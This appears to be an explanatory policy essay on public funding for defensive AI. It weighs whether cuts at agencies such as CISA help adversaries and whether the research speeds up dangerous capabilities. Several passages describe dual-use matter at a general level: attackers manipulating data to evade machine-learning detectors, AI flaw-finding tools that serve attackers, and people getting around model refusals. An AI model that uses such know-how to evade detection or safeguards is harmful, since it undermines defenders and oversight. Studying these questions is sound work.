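# Public Funding for Defensive AI Research: Whether Cuts Help Adversaries and Whether Funding Speeds Up Dangerous Capabilities

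## What defensive AI research is and who pays for it

Defensive AI is artificial intelligence that people build or use to prevent, detect, stop or repair harm, including harm that others do with AI. Governments pay for research into such systems, including programs that find and fix software faults, check orders for dangerous DNA, or detect faked video. People disagree about whether cuts to this funding leave openings for adversaries, meaning hostile states, criminal groups and anyone else who attacks deliberately. They also disagree about whether the research itself adds to the danger, since a tool that finds flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker too.

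*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), written for a policy audience in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes models built only to detect misuse, flag anomalies and act fast enough to limit the damage. Developers train them on records of normal activity and known attacks so that they can recognise departures from normal. Nouri distinguished this approach from two policies the US government already relied on, which were denying advanced chips to rivals and asking AI companies to put guardrails on their products. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make sarin has a guardrail, but it does not monitor other activity for threats.

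His example from cyber defence is a model trained on a power grid's usual readings. If code runs silently at a substation or voltages drift, the model raises the alarm before equipment is damaged. In biosecurity, a model in a DNA manufacturer's production line compares every requested sequence with a database of pathogen fragments and halts production if it finds toxin genes. Against fabricated media, models trained on verified archives and account behaviour could flag synthetic images or coordinated bots before they spread. These defences are at very different stages. Banks and email providers have long used anomaly detectors against fraud and phishing, but Nouri concedes that tools for spotting fabricated media are not keeping up.

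A defender also cannot buy such a system once and leave it unchanged. As Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained, machine-learning defences depend on patterns in data, and attackers can manipulate those patterns to evade detection. Hardening a system against this manipulation often makes it less accurate, because it can no longer use some helpful patterns. A hardened antivirus program may therefore get worse at recognising new malware. Much of the research is about managing that trade-off.

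### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose the software in an infusion pump, the bedside machine that meters a drug into a patient's vein, has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, funds work on this kind of equipment. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* sets out the aims. The details of the method below come from work on ordinary software, where the method is further along.

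One technique for finding software flaws, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. In another, a large language model reads the code, marks suspicious places and writes an input to trigger each suspected flaw. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the systems that finalists built for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a public contest in finding and fixing flaws, and found that most teams pursued both techniques. The two help each other. For example, even a failed attempt by the language model can give the fuzzer a better place to start. The result is a "proof of vulnerability", an input that makes the program misbehave and so shows the software's maintainers that the flaw is real.

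Next the system proposes a patch, a change to the code that repairs the flaw. Zhang and colleagues add the easily overlooked condition that the software must still do its job afterwards. Disconnecting the pump from the hospital network would close many security holes, but nurses would lose whatever they used the connection for.

The next step is to test the patch. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes a routine in which an AI agent edits a copy of the code. After each edit, a checker compiles the program with a tool that catches illegal uses of memory, replays the input that caused the original crash, and reruns the project's own tests. If a check fails, the agent receives the error output and tries again, for at most 150 turns. The run ends when a patch passes all three checks. A patch can pass and still be wrong, because a project's tests cover only what its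 developers thought to test, so these checks may not be enough for a pump. A team at Northeastern University, with money from ARPA-H, plans "digital twins", software replicas of a hospital's devices on which staff could see what a patch would disrupt before they touched a real machine.

Finally, the hospital's IT staff install the patch. Health care takes an average of 491 days to patch software, according to Jen Roberts of ARPA-H, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. Her agency pays for a remedy, so she had reason to stress the delay, but installation would probably still be the slowest step even if it took a fraction of that time. ARPA-H hopes to cut the delay to days.

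Research is inventing and trying out methods for finding flaws, patching them and testing the patches. Installing the patches is part of operations, the daily work of defence. Finding and patching flaws also become operations once a manufacturer runs a finished flaw-finding tool on its pumps every night.

### Research, evaluation and operations

Public spending in this field goes to three things: research, testing and evaluation, and operations. People who argue about "cuts" often mean different ones. Research money pays for the development of new tools and methods. Testing and evaluation money pays for measuring, for example, whether a defensive tool works or whether a general-purpose model could help someone mount an attack. Operations money pays the people who share warnings, respond to incidents and help operators repair their systems.

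At a Senate hearing in November 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin objected to proposed cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that her example was a threat to water systems, which the agency had identified in July and briefed states about. Identifying threats and briefing states is operational work rather than research. Losing it might hurt a water company quite soon, but paying a university to design a better detector has to be justified on other grounds.

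Several of the main funders mostly fund research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays outside teams to try high-risk ideas and sometimes publishes the resulting tools for anyone to adopt. It did so after its AI Cyber Challenge, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The National Science Foundation (NSF) invests in fundamental research, which NSF's *Super Intelligence* distinguishes from its support for using AI across the sciences. The Energy Department supports research through its Office of Science and national laboratories.

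The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops guidelines, voluntary standards and ways of measuring AI systems. In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it had also joined the Genesis Mission, a government-wide effort to speed up science with AI, under an agreement with the Energy Department's Office of Science. One of its contributions is a centre, run with the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, where NIST wants to develop AI agents that detect and remedy cyberthreats to power grids, water plants and hospitals. A cut to "NIST's AI work" could therefore fall on research or on evaluation, depending on the programme.

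NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests commercial models for abilities that could threaten national security, by voluntary agreement with their developers. NIST's page under the center's new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks it concentrates on. Some of its agreements let government evaluators examine a model before and after its public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies ways to guard against them.

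CISA has an operational role, warning the owners of critical infrastructure about threats and helping them respond. ExecutiveGov's *Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio Nominated to Lead CISA* reported that, under an October 2026 strategy, the agency also intends to find and remove intruders already inside those systems.

In these American names, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for machines that surpass people at every intellectual task. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. The order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence.

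### Who benefits, and who pays

A technology is dual-use if it can be used both to protect and to harm. For example, the input that proves the pump's flaw to its manufacturer is also what an attacker would want first. Hawksbill, one of the teams that ARPA-H funds, is building a model of how expert hackers think and make decisions, to better detect flaws in hospital equipment. Attackers might want that model too.

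The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a starker case from biology. Researchers took a tool designed to make molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, used it to make them more toxic. Dual-use work can still help one side more than the other. A software patch, for example, mainly helps defenders, although an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then target everyone who has yet to install the patch.

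That comparison is called the offence–defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with how easy it is to defend. Better AI does not by itself favour either side. An attacker using AI to find flaws may need only one, while a defender with the same tool can search first and repair what it finds. Bengio and colleagues expect the balance to depend partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards for deployment. They also say that there are no standard methods for assuring the quality of AI security tools, so a power company hesitates to install one, while attackers will use tools without that assurance. If they are right, funding evaluation could shift the balance towards defenders even without better tools.

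A policy of differential technology development tries to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A grant that sped up both equally would not meet this goal, even if every defender ended up with better tools. One state's protective measures can also look threatening to another and lead it to arm in response, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. Research on finding flaws is an obvious candidate for this problem, because an outsider cannot easily tell what its owner will do with the flaws.

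A bank that stops a fraud keeps the money, so banks buy fraud detectors. But a patch to a free software library protects everyone who installs it, whether or not they paid for it, so each user has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Economists call such a patch a public good and expect private buyers to provide too little of it, which is the argument for government funding. That argument does not cover all defensive AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Roberts described regional hospitals as "target rich, but cyber poor". A hospital that cannot afford a product already on sale needs a subsidy more than it needs research. Public money may also replace private spending that would have happened anyway (crowding out) or draw in more of it (crowding in), so the size of a grant is a poor guide to how much extra work it produces.

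### Three meanings of "strategic vacuum"

Opponents of cuts warn of a strategic vacuum, in which a government withdraws and others exploit or occupy the gap it leaves. The warning can refer to three different events.

In the simplest case, cuts leave targets undefended and adversaries attack them. This is the fear behind Slotkin's question about the water systems. The evidence for it would be attacks that the lost defences would have stopped or weakened.

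In a second sense, adversaries take the lead in the technology. For example, American laboratories might stop developing flaw-finding tools while Chinese laboratories build better ones. This can happen without anyone suffering an attack, and the way to check for it is to compare what each side's tools can do. A narrowing gap would not show that cuts were responsible, because it can have other causes. Nouri describes China catching up in AI hardware, but he attributes this to American export controls, which pushed Chinese firms to build their own, not to cuts in American research.

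The third meaning is that someone else takes over the government's role. If NIST stopped testing commercial models, the British institute, a company or a rival state might do more of it. The replacement may be friendly and may even do the job better, in which case the government would lose only its influence, without any loss of protection for the public. The US government evidently values that influence, since the tasks NIST gives its centre include working to ensure American dominance of international standards.

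Cuts to operations can expose a target within weeks. Cancelling a research programme does not weaken existing defences, and any harm may take years to appear.

### Four positions

Opponents of cuts argue that public defensive research and operations protect things nobody else will protect, and that adversaries fill the gaps when funding is cut. Others argue that the funding itself speeds up dangerous capabilities, because the methods defenders develop also help attackers and may provoke rival states. A third group doubts that more public money is the remedy. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, told senators, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security", according to MeriTalk. A fourth group wants governments to fund only work expected to help defenders more than attackers.

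## The case that cuts leave gaps which adversaries fill

The warning predates the recent cuts. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals, published its final report on AI and American security. Schmidt and Work summed up the report's message in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

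Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, who study AI and cybersecurity at CSET, make a more recent version of the case in *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026). They argue that investing in defence is the only long-term answer to AI-powered hacking, but that the federal government has taken resources from agencies such as CISA and that AI companies can make up only part of the loss.

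The case rests on five claims: markets supply too little defence, companies protect themselves rather than the country, limits on access to powerful models only delay attackers, attackers keep working whatever the government does, and lost expertise takes years to replace.

### Why markets supply too little defence

A company with weak security puts other people at risk. If criminals break into a payroll firm, for example, they may get the bank details of workers who never chose that firm. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that private firms may therefore rationally spend less on security than would be best for society. The White House's *Fighting Cybersecurity Threats to the Growing Economy* concludes that regulators often have to make up the difference with penalties and incentives. These could also address the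 problem without any research funding.

The size of the shortfall is hard to know. The Benton Institute's *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* gives the council's estimate of total damage in 2016, between $57 billion and $109 billion. But that total includes stolen business secrets and interrupted sales, which victims already had good reason to prevent.

Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to resilience, meaning a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Everyone benefits a little from resilience, so no single party has much reason to pay for it. AI developers would bear only some of the harm from the risks they create, which weakens their incentive too. Known spending on resilience is small compared with spending on AI.

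However, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well these measures work against AI-related harm. This weakens the claim of underinvestment, because it is hard to show that a society spends too little on something without knowing what more money would achieve. They also mention ways for governments to encourage investment without paying for research directly, including tax credits, liability rules and promises to buy a product once someone develops it.

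### An illustrative example: one tool and 100 utilities

Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool that finds flaws in water-plant software costs $5 million to develop and would save each of 100 utilities $200,000 in losses from attacks. The total benefit is $20 million, four times the cost. Yet no utility would pay to develop it alone, because that would mean spending $5 million to save $200,000.

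If all 100 utilities pool their money, each pays $50,000 and comes out $150,000 ahead. A group of 25 would break even, and any larger group would gain. But if anyone can use the finished tool, a utility gains more by not paying. If 40 utilities pay $125,000 each, they gain $75,000 apiece, while the other 60 gain the full $200,000. Managers who expect this will wait for others to pay, and the tool may never be built.

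A contract that takes effect only if all 100 utilities sign would remove the temptation to wait, because a utility that refused would lose the tool too. It would also let one stubborn or bankrupt utility block the project. Even so, 100 utilities with a trade association are more likely to reach a deal than a whole nation. Economists usually assume that a whole nation shares the benefits of defence, and conclude that a national government must provide it. *Polycentric Defense* (Coyne and Goodman, 2020) examines whether that conclusion holds when a smaller group benefits.

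An insurer could pay for the tool without any agreement among the utilities. If it covered all their losses, it would spend $5 million, avoid $20 million in claims, and keep the difference or pass some of it on in lower premiums. But policies usually cover only part of a loss. If these paid 40 per cent, the insurer would save $80,000 per utility and would need at least 63 of the 100 as customers to recover its $5 million. It would also have to know roughly how much the tool saves, which could be difficult because firms are reluctant to share information about past attacks. The White House page describes this reluctance as an obstacle to the insurance market.

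A software company might solve the problem more simply. If it can withhold the tool from utilities that don't pay, it can charge $100,000 for a licence and collect $10 million, twice its costs. Each customer would still gain $100,000. So the market may still supply the tool even if no utility would buy it alone. The market is likely to fail where people who don't pay get the benefit anyway, as with a patch to free software. It may also fail where much of the loss falls on people outside the deal, such as households left without water.

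The example also depends on the tool working, which nobody knows when the research starts. With a one-in-four chance of success, the expected benefit falls to $5 million and the project only breaks even. At one in ten, it falls to $2 million, and a government would do better to spend the money elsewhere. The public-good argument supports funding some research that companies would not, but each project must still be worth its cost.

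### What companies protect

AI companies do spend money on defence. Ji and Lohn mention Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which aim to secure critical infrastructure and open-source software. They accept that the companies have real reasons to do this, including good publicity and the safety of software the companies use themselves. But they expect the companies to do only as much as those reasons justify. A company wants to limit its liability and avoid blame, and it can do both without protecting a small town's water supply.

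*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, by Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a similar distinction. Large technology companies have the money and the motive to protect themselves and their users. Open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities are likely to lag because they often lack money, urgency and technical staff. Kuntz and Williams concede that the gap may be shrinking for small businesses, since those that move their data to cloud servers can expect the same standard of protection as large corporations. Google.org paid for the report, and Google sells cloud services, but the point is reasonable and weakens the case for public funding.

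Critics complain that companies research what is profitable. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* objected that commercial agendas were dictating the future of AI, and it called for public money for areas that might not attract much private investment. Nouri wrote that companies spend far more on capability than on safety. Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation* lists security and assurance (checking that a system behaves as it should) among the kinds of AI research that might lack a direct commercial incentive.

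This complaint is now weaker for work on finding software flaws. AI companies sell models and tools that do this, so a public grant for another such tool may duplicate their work. The complaint still applies to the later stages of a repair. Ji and Lohn think the real challenge is making sure patches work and installing them without breaking anything, especially in infrastructure that is fragile, understaffed and never allowed to stop. Finding better ways to test patches on such equipment takes research that AI companies have less reason to do.

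### Why limits on access only buy time

Governments would have less need to pay for defence if they could keep powerful models away from attackers. The United States tried something like this in June 2026, when government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

The government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and later revoked them. Ji and Lohn regard the controls as a temporary solution at best, noting that OpenAI was close behind with GPT-5.5. The Chinese company Z.ai then released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify. Early research suggested that it might match the leading American models at cybersecurity. CSIS reports that, by most assessments, China either already has such capabilities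 or is slightly less than a year from having them.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, takes the same trend further in *Locked Down*, where he expects open models on consumer hardware to eventually pose today's most serious risks unless someone intervenes. He also expects governments to intervene and tighten their control over advanced AI. If they did so effectively, restrictions might gain much more time than Ji and Lohn allow. But one government cannot easily withdraw a model that people in other countries have already downloaded.

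Extra time still helps if defenders use it. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes a White House strategy to do so by fixing as many software flaws as possible before adversaries had similar models. According to CFR, the administration then abruptly changed course. CSIS also wants the government to use any lead to fix flaws. It wants officials who discover an unknown flaw while reviewing a new model to have it fixed rather than keep it for spying, because a rival could find it within months.

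A lead that short is a better argument for funding operations than for funding research. A research grant awarded today might take three years to produce a usable tool. If hostile states will have powerful hacking models within one year, defenders will have to rely on the tools they already have, and money for installing patches would do more good. Research could still help against later models, so the argument supports research only for people who expect the contest to continue.

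### Attackers stay, experts leave

Attackers do not stop when publicly funded defensive research stops. The commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* described defending against machine-speed attacks without AI as "an invitation to disaster", because human operators could not keep up. This is hard to dispute, but it is true with or without cuts. It shows that a country needs AI defences, but not how much of the work the government should fund.

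Issue One's *America Exposed* (2025), an advocacy report by Liana Keesing and Lila Batcheller, makes the stronger claim that Russia, China and Iran have noticed the American cuts and are stepping up their attacks in response. If so, cuts would cause attacks as well as weaken protection against them. The report lists cuts to operations, including staff at CISA and an FBI task force on foreign influence, but not to AI research.

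They also note reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff. Schmidt and Work had already called the shortage of skilled people the "single greatest inhibitor" to buying, building and using AI for national security, and wanted to create entirely new ways of training and recruiting them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. This worry extends beyond the administration's critics. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute asks Congress to increase funding for CAISI, protect its work from political turnover and make it easier to hire AI experts.

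The claim that expertise takes years to replace is plausible, but the people who make it have not measured how long it takes, which probably depends on the job. The America First Policy Institute also proposes a part-time reserve of technologists, which might bring in programmers fairly quickly. An analyst who knows whom to call at each water utility, and has those people's trust, would be harder to replace.

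The loss of staff is mainly a reason to protect operations and evaluation from cuts, but it is also a reason to protect research, because research trains people. The Atlantic Council warns that when researchers cannot get enough computing power, fewer people develop the skills that companies rely on. Cutting university research could therefore leave companies and the government short of defenders some years later, even if the cancelled project would have failed.

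### What the money would buy

The people who make this case mostly ask for more than research. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* came closest to proposing a research programme. It called for DARPA to fund several projects to detect AI-made propaganda, trace it to its source and disrupt it. It also found too little research on protecting AI systems themselves, and cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their AI systems. Yet it warned that AI cannot defend inherently vulnerable infrastructure, and urged Congress to address ordinary security weaknesses as well.

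The commission also set a much larger target of $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026. Actual spending was about $3.3 billion in 2025, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. The target covered AI research of every kind, so the shortfall is weak evidence about funding for defensive research.

Ji and Lohn want leaders to measure how exposed the country is, test how systems perform under attack and shorten recovery times. They add that many of the most urgent fixes don't involve AI. Their article is often a better argument for restoring CISA than for funding a new detector. They say the federal government has traditionally collected intelligence from public and private sources and turned it into guidance for everyone else, and they want it to continue.

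In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, Kuntz and Williams ask Congress for money to help open-source projects, small businesses and utilities find and repair flaws. They also propose a national system for tracking breaches. CISA would design it, and a new federally funded research and development centre would handle much of the routine data. The centre would spend much of its time on operations rather than research, such as sorting breach reports and coordinating patches. Kuntz and Williams also want public money for academics to evaluate powerful models after release.

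Their assessment of the technology also gives some support to research, since they found that the strongest results for AI-enabled defence still come from controlled or pilot settings. Somebody has to test whether these systems work in an old power plant, and a plant's owner has little reason to pay for a trial whose results are mostly useful to other plants.

The economics of free riding helps explain why research and operations need different kinds of support. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everyone's combined effort from systems that are only as reliable as their least careful member. *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* also describes his "best shot" case, in which reliability depends only on the greatest single effort.

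Developing a flaw-finding tool is close to a best-shot problem. Once one team publishes an excellent tool, everyone can use it and weaker tools add little, so a single successful grant can serve the whole country. Installing patches on a shared network is closer to a weakest-link problem, because an attacker can enter through any utility that has not installed them. Extra money for the best-defended utility achieves almost nothing, and support has to reach the worst-defended ones every year.

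### From a gap to an adversary's gain

If all five claims are true, a country has less defence than it should, and a cut would probably make this worse. But it does not follow that adversaries gain. In the example of the 100 utilities, failure to develop the tool costs society $15 million whether the attackers are foreign spies, local criminals or teenagers. The loss is the same if no government ever funded the tool.

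A cut helps an adversary only if three more things happen: nobody else replaces the lost work, attackers reach the targets it protected, and they succeed where the old defences would have stopped them. Ji and Lohn themselves describe a case in which others partly replaced the lost work. They write that AI companies filled the gap after the government cut CISA's resources and moved some of its authority elsewhere. They consider the companies a poor substitute, and they may be right, but that is still different from adversaries filling the gap.

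Issue One names adversaries and says they are "already exploiting the vacuum". But two of its three case studies on critical infrastructure, the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 and the Log4j software flaw of 2021–22, came years before the cuts. They can show why a country might want a strong cyber agency, but not what happened after it weakened one. The third is a ransomware attack on the city of St. Paul in 2025. Its timing fits, but criminals were attacking American cities long before then, so this attack alone cannot show that a fully staffed CISA would have prevented it.

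The claim is even harder to test when applied to research. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Big Beautiful Blunder on AI* warns that cuts to science create a weakness that adversaries, China above all, "will eagerly exploit". The article objects to a policy that favours AI research while taking money from other sciences, and the concern is that China will pull ahead in technology. Even if China did, that would not show that cutting defensive AI research was a mistake.

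Better evidence would come from comparing utilities that lost federal help with similar utilities that kept it. A general rise in attacks would not show that the cuts were responsible, because better hacking tools would increase attacks even without the cuts.

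## The case that funding defensive AI speeds up dangerous capabilities

Some critics think defensive AI research can do harm, while opponents of cuts tend to assume that it is at worst a waste of money. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, warns that well-intentioned AI research for resilience may make risks worse, because capabilities built to counter AI-enabled threats can also speed up attacks. It cites research suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

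Bengio and colleagues say that policymakers, investors and researchers have to consider what new harms a defensive technology might make possible, as well as its immediate value. They do not call for cuts. Their report makes no policy recommendations, and the chapter that contains the warning also describes a shortage of money for resilience.

Funding defensive AI could cause harm in four ways. Attackers may be able to use the same tools as defenders. Knowledge may reach them through publication, theft or staff who change jobs. Rival states may mistake the research for preparation for an attack and arm in response. The money may also speed up AI development as a whole.

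### One tool with two uses

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) illustrates the overlap between attack and defence with penetration testing, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find weak points. An AI system that automates this work shows defenders what to fix, but it also lets attackers find and exploit the same weaknesses. A grant for a better tool therefore makes attacks easier if attackers can get the tool, or build something like it, and use it on systems before their owners fix the flaws.

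Helping attackers and defenders equally would still leave some organizations less safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new tool lets both sides find a flaw in 6 days instead of 60. A company that patches its servers overnight would benefit. But Jen Roberts of ARPA-H gave 491 days as the average time to install a patch in health care. A hospital that took that long would be open to attack 54 days earlier than without the tool, and would stay open for about 16 months.

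The best reply is that defenders can search for flaws first. A software company can run the tool on its code and fix the flaws it finds before release, when attackers do not yet have the program. This works better for new software than for the old systems in many hospitals and water plants, which attackers can already examine.

Tools can also make a rare skill common. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) gives the example of IDA Pro, a program that helped many more people take software apart to work out how it functions. AI could similarly help more people find software flaws, leaving experienced researchers free for harder problems. Criminals can learn the skill too, so this favours defenders only if more of them take it up.

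*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the overall balance between AI's harmful and protective capabilities "unclear and often contentious". There may be no single answer for all defensive AI. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from CNAS, argues that the advantage varies by tool and that research decisions can change it. The objection to funding is stronger for a tool that breaks into networks than for one that tests patches, because an attacker hardly needs the latter.

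### How knowledge reaches attackers

Publication is the simplest route. When DARPA released tools from its AI Cyber Challenge for anyone to adopt, criminals could download them too.

Defensive research can also reach attackers through theft, although the best-known case involves tools built for attack. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that most experts attribute to the US National Security Agency. Criminals or spies soon built one of them into WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. Material stolen from a defensive laboratory could do similar damage, especially if it included a list of unpatched flaws.

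Knowledge also moves without anyone breaking a rule. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026), which examines research in Estonia, describes shared methods, staff, infrastructure and ways of evaluating systems as channels between civilian and defence research on AI. A researcher who learns to find flaws while on a public grant can use that skill for any later employer. Most such moves are presumably harmless, and the existence of these channels does not show how often useful skills reach an adversary.

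The forum essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* doubts that aiming AI at defence would contain the danger. It argues that people can get around the refusals built into current models, but treats this as a minor problem. The problem it considers fatal is that AI speeds up science in general. If that is right, a laboratory could keep its own results completely secure and still add to the knowledge that makes weapons easier to build.

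*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the main reply to this case. It argues that adversaries will explore these methods independently, so avoiding them may leave defenders unprepared. The paper acknowledges that offensive research can leak, and argues that it should take place only in secure, well-governed environments and only to strengthen defences.

Restricting access is sensible for the most dangerous tools, but it weakens the case for public funding, much of which was that everyone could use the results. Volunteers who maintain a free software library cannot use a tool that is locked in a secure laboratory. The laboratory could run the tool for them and send them the patches, which would share most of the benefit, but somebody would have to pay for that service every year after the research grant ended.

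### When protection alarms a rival

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when other states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If they can tell, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether research on finding flaws is meant for defense or attack. Suppose the United States pays for a system that finds flaws in a popular make of router, which Chinese ministries also use. Chinese officials cannot see whether the Americans report every flaw to the manufacturer or keep some for spying, so they assume the worst and pay for attack tools of their own. American officials notice and do the same. Both sides would have reason to be suspicious. CSIS urged American officials to get newly discovered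 flaws fixed rather than keep them, and Americans have similar worries about China's hacking competitions.

Defenses may also make a country more willing to fight. If it expects to shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation, it has less to fear from striking first. The same could be true of self-spreading malware, which may come back and damage the country that released it. A government that had secretly patched its own networks would worry less about this.

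An essay from the blog The Course Correct uses this kind of reasoning to argue against "defensive acceleration", an approach that seeks safety by speeding up protective technologies. The approach is best known from the writing of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The essay defines the offence–defence balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's cost. Any two rivals have two such balances, one for each direction of attack, because either might attack the other.

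In the essay's example, an imaginary Countryland must spend 3 on attack for every 1 that Nationplace spends on defence, a balance of 3. Nationplace must spend only 1 on attack for every 6 that Countryland spends on defence, a balance of 1/6. The product of the two balances is 1/2. A product below 1 means that attacking costs at least one country less than defending costs the other, which is dangerous even though the first balance looked safe.

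Countryland then builds walls that raise the second balance from 1/6 to 1 and the product to 3, so defence now has the advantage. But a third country, Stateground, has biological weapons that it has never used because the disease might spread back to its own people. The walls would keep the disease inside Countryland, so a defence built against one enemy makes it safer for another to attack.

The figures are invented, and the author concedes that nobody has settled how to combine the balances among several countries. The essay shows that a defence can backfire, but not how often this happens. The author still supports "careful defensive steering" but wants more attention paid to alliances and political institutions.

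Evidence about real governments is limited. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, argues that closer ties between AI companies and armed forces could increase distrust between countries. She writes mainly about military technology, including drones, and calls her conclusions "inevitably speculative". A university grant for patching infusion pumps is much less likely to cause such distrust.

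A government can also make its intentions easier to see by publishing its patches. Published patches protect its rivals' computers too, so unlike secret ones, they give it no advantage in a first strike. Outsiders could never be sure that the government was reporting every flaw it found, but a steady stream of published patches would be some evidence of good faith. Cutting the research would not necessarily reassure them, because the government could still be looking for flaws to exploit.

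### Whether the money speeds up all AI

A defensive grant pays for computing power, trains people and produces methods, all of which can serve other purposes. For example, an AI agent can repair a program by editing it until it passes automatic checks. Developers train general-purpose models on similar tasks, which a computer can mark right or wrong, so a public collection of software flaws with a checker for each repair would make good training material. A model trained on it would probably get better at programming in general.

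Defence spending has had larger effects of this kind. Bego notes that Silicon Valley grew out of defence contracting, and she expects today's military spending on AI to help smaller countries build up their own AI industries.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that even slight speed-ups matter. The essay is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, rather than public budgets. It rejects the excuse that somebody else would soon have done the same work. It argues that early progress compounds, and that if all researchers dismiss their own contributions as negligible, those contributions add up.

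A critic in the comments replied that compounding makes no difference if capability grows exponentially, because a one-off gain then brings every later milestone forward by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make that gain. For example, if capability doubles every year and a grant raises it once by 1 per cent, every later milestone arrives about five days sooner (log₂(1.01) years).

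The critic is right about compounding, but small gains do add up, as the essay argues. A hundred such grants would bring each milestone forward by about 17 months. A grant could do more harm if it raised the growth rate, perhaps by attracting investors. If it made growth 1 per cent faster, a milestone ten years away would arrive 36 days sooner, and later milestones would move by more.

Real grants probably matter much less than this. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in seed grants for protecting society's systems. Private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. If progress depended only on money, and all £4 million had gone into general AI, the grants would have advanced the field by little more than an hour. Money is a crude guide, though, because a cheap idea can be very important. DARPA helped create the internet,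 and its budget is small beside today's AI investment.

If companies would soon have produced the same methods anyway, as this reply assumes, the grant did little harm but also little good. Supporters of funding need to argue that a grant adds a lot to defence and hardly anything to AI in general. That is plausible for research on patching infusion pumps, but less so for research on better coding agents.

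### Calls to stop or wait

Some writers go further than Bengio and colleagues. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* would allow work that advances AI only if there are "overwhelmingly convincing arguments" that its benefit to alignment outweighs the damage. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues for more spending on lobbying, advocacy and policy, taking money from research if necessary. *The case for stopping AI safety research* states the strongest conclusion in its title, and one commenter on it treated alignment research as simply a kind of capabilities research.

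These are forum posts about making AI systems themselves safe. Their reasoning could apply to a public grant that improved general-purpose models, but it is a weak argument against one that paid to test patches in an old power station.

In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) urge AI researchers to avoid military funding where they can, even for basic research, because it brings universities and armed forces together and helps people and knowledge move between them. They recommend government money for civilian science instead. By this standard, a researcher should turn down money from DARPA, which belongs to the Defense Department, but could accept NSF money for the same project. They object to weapons and military influence, so their argument would not rule out defensive AI research funded by a civilian agency.

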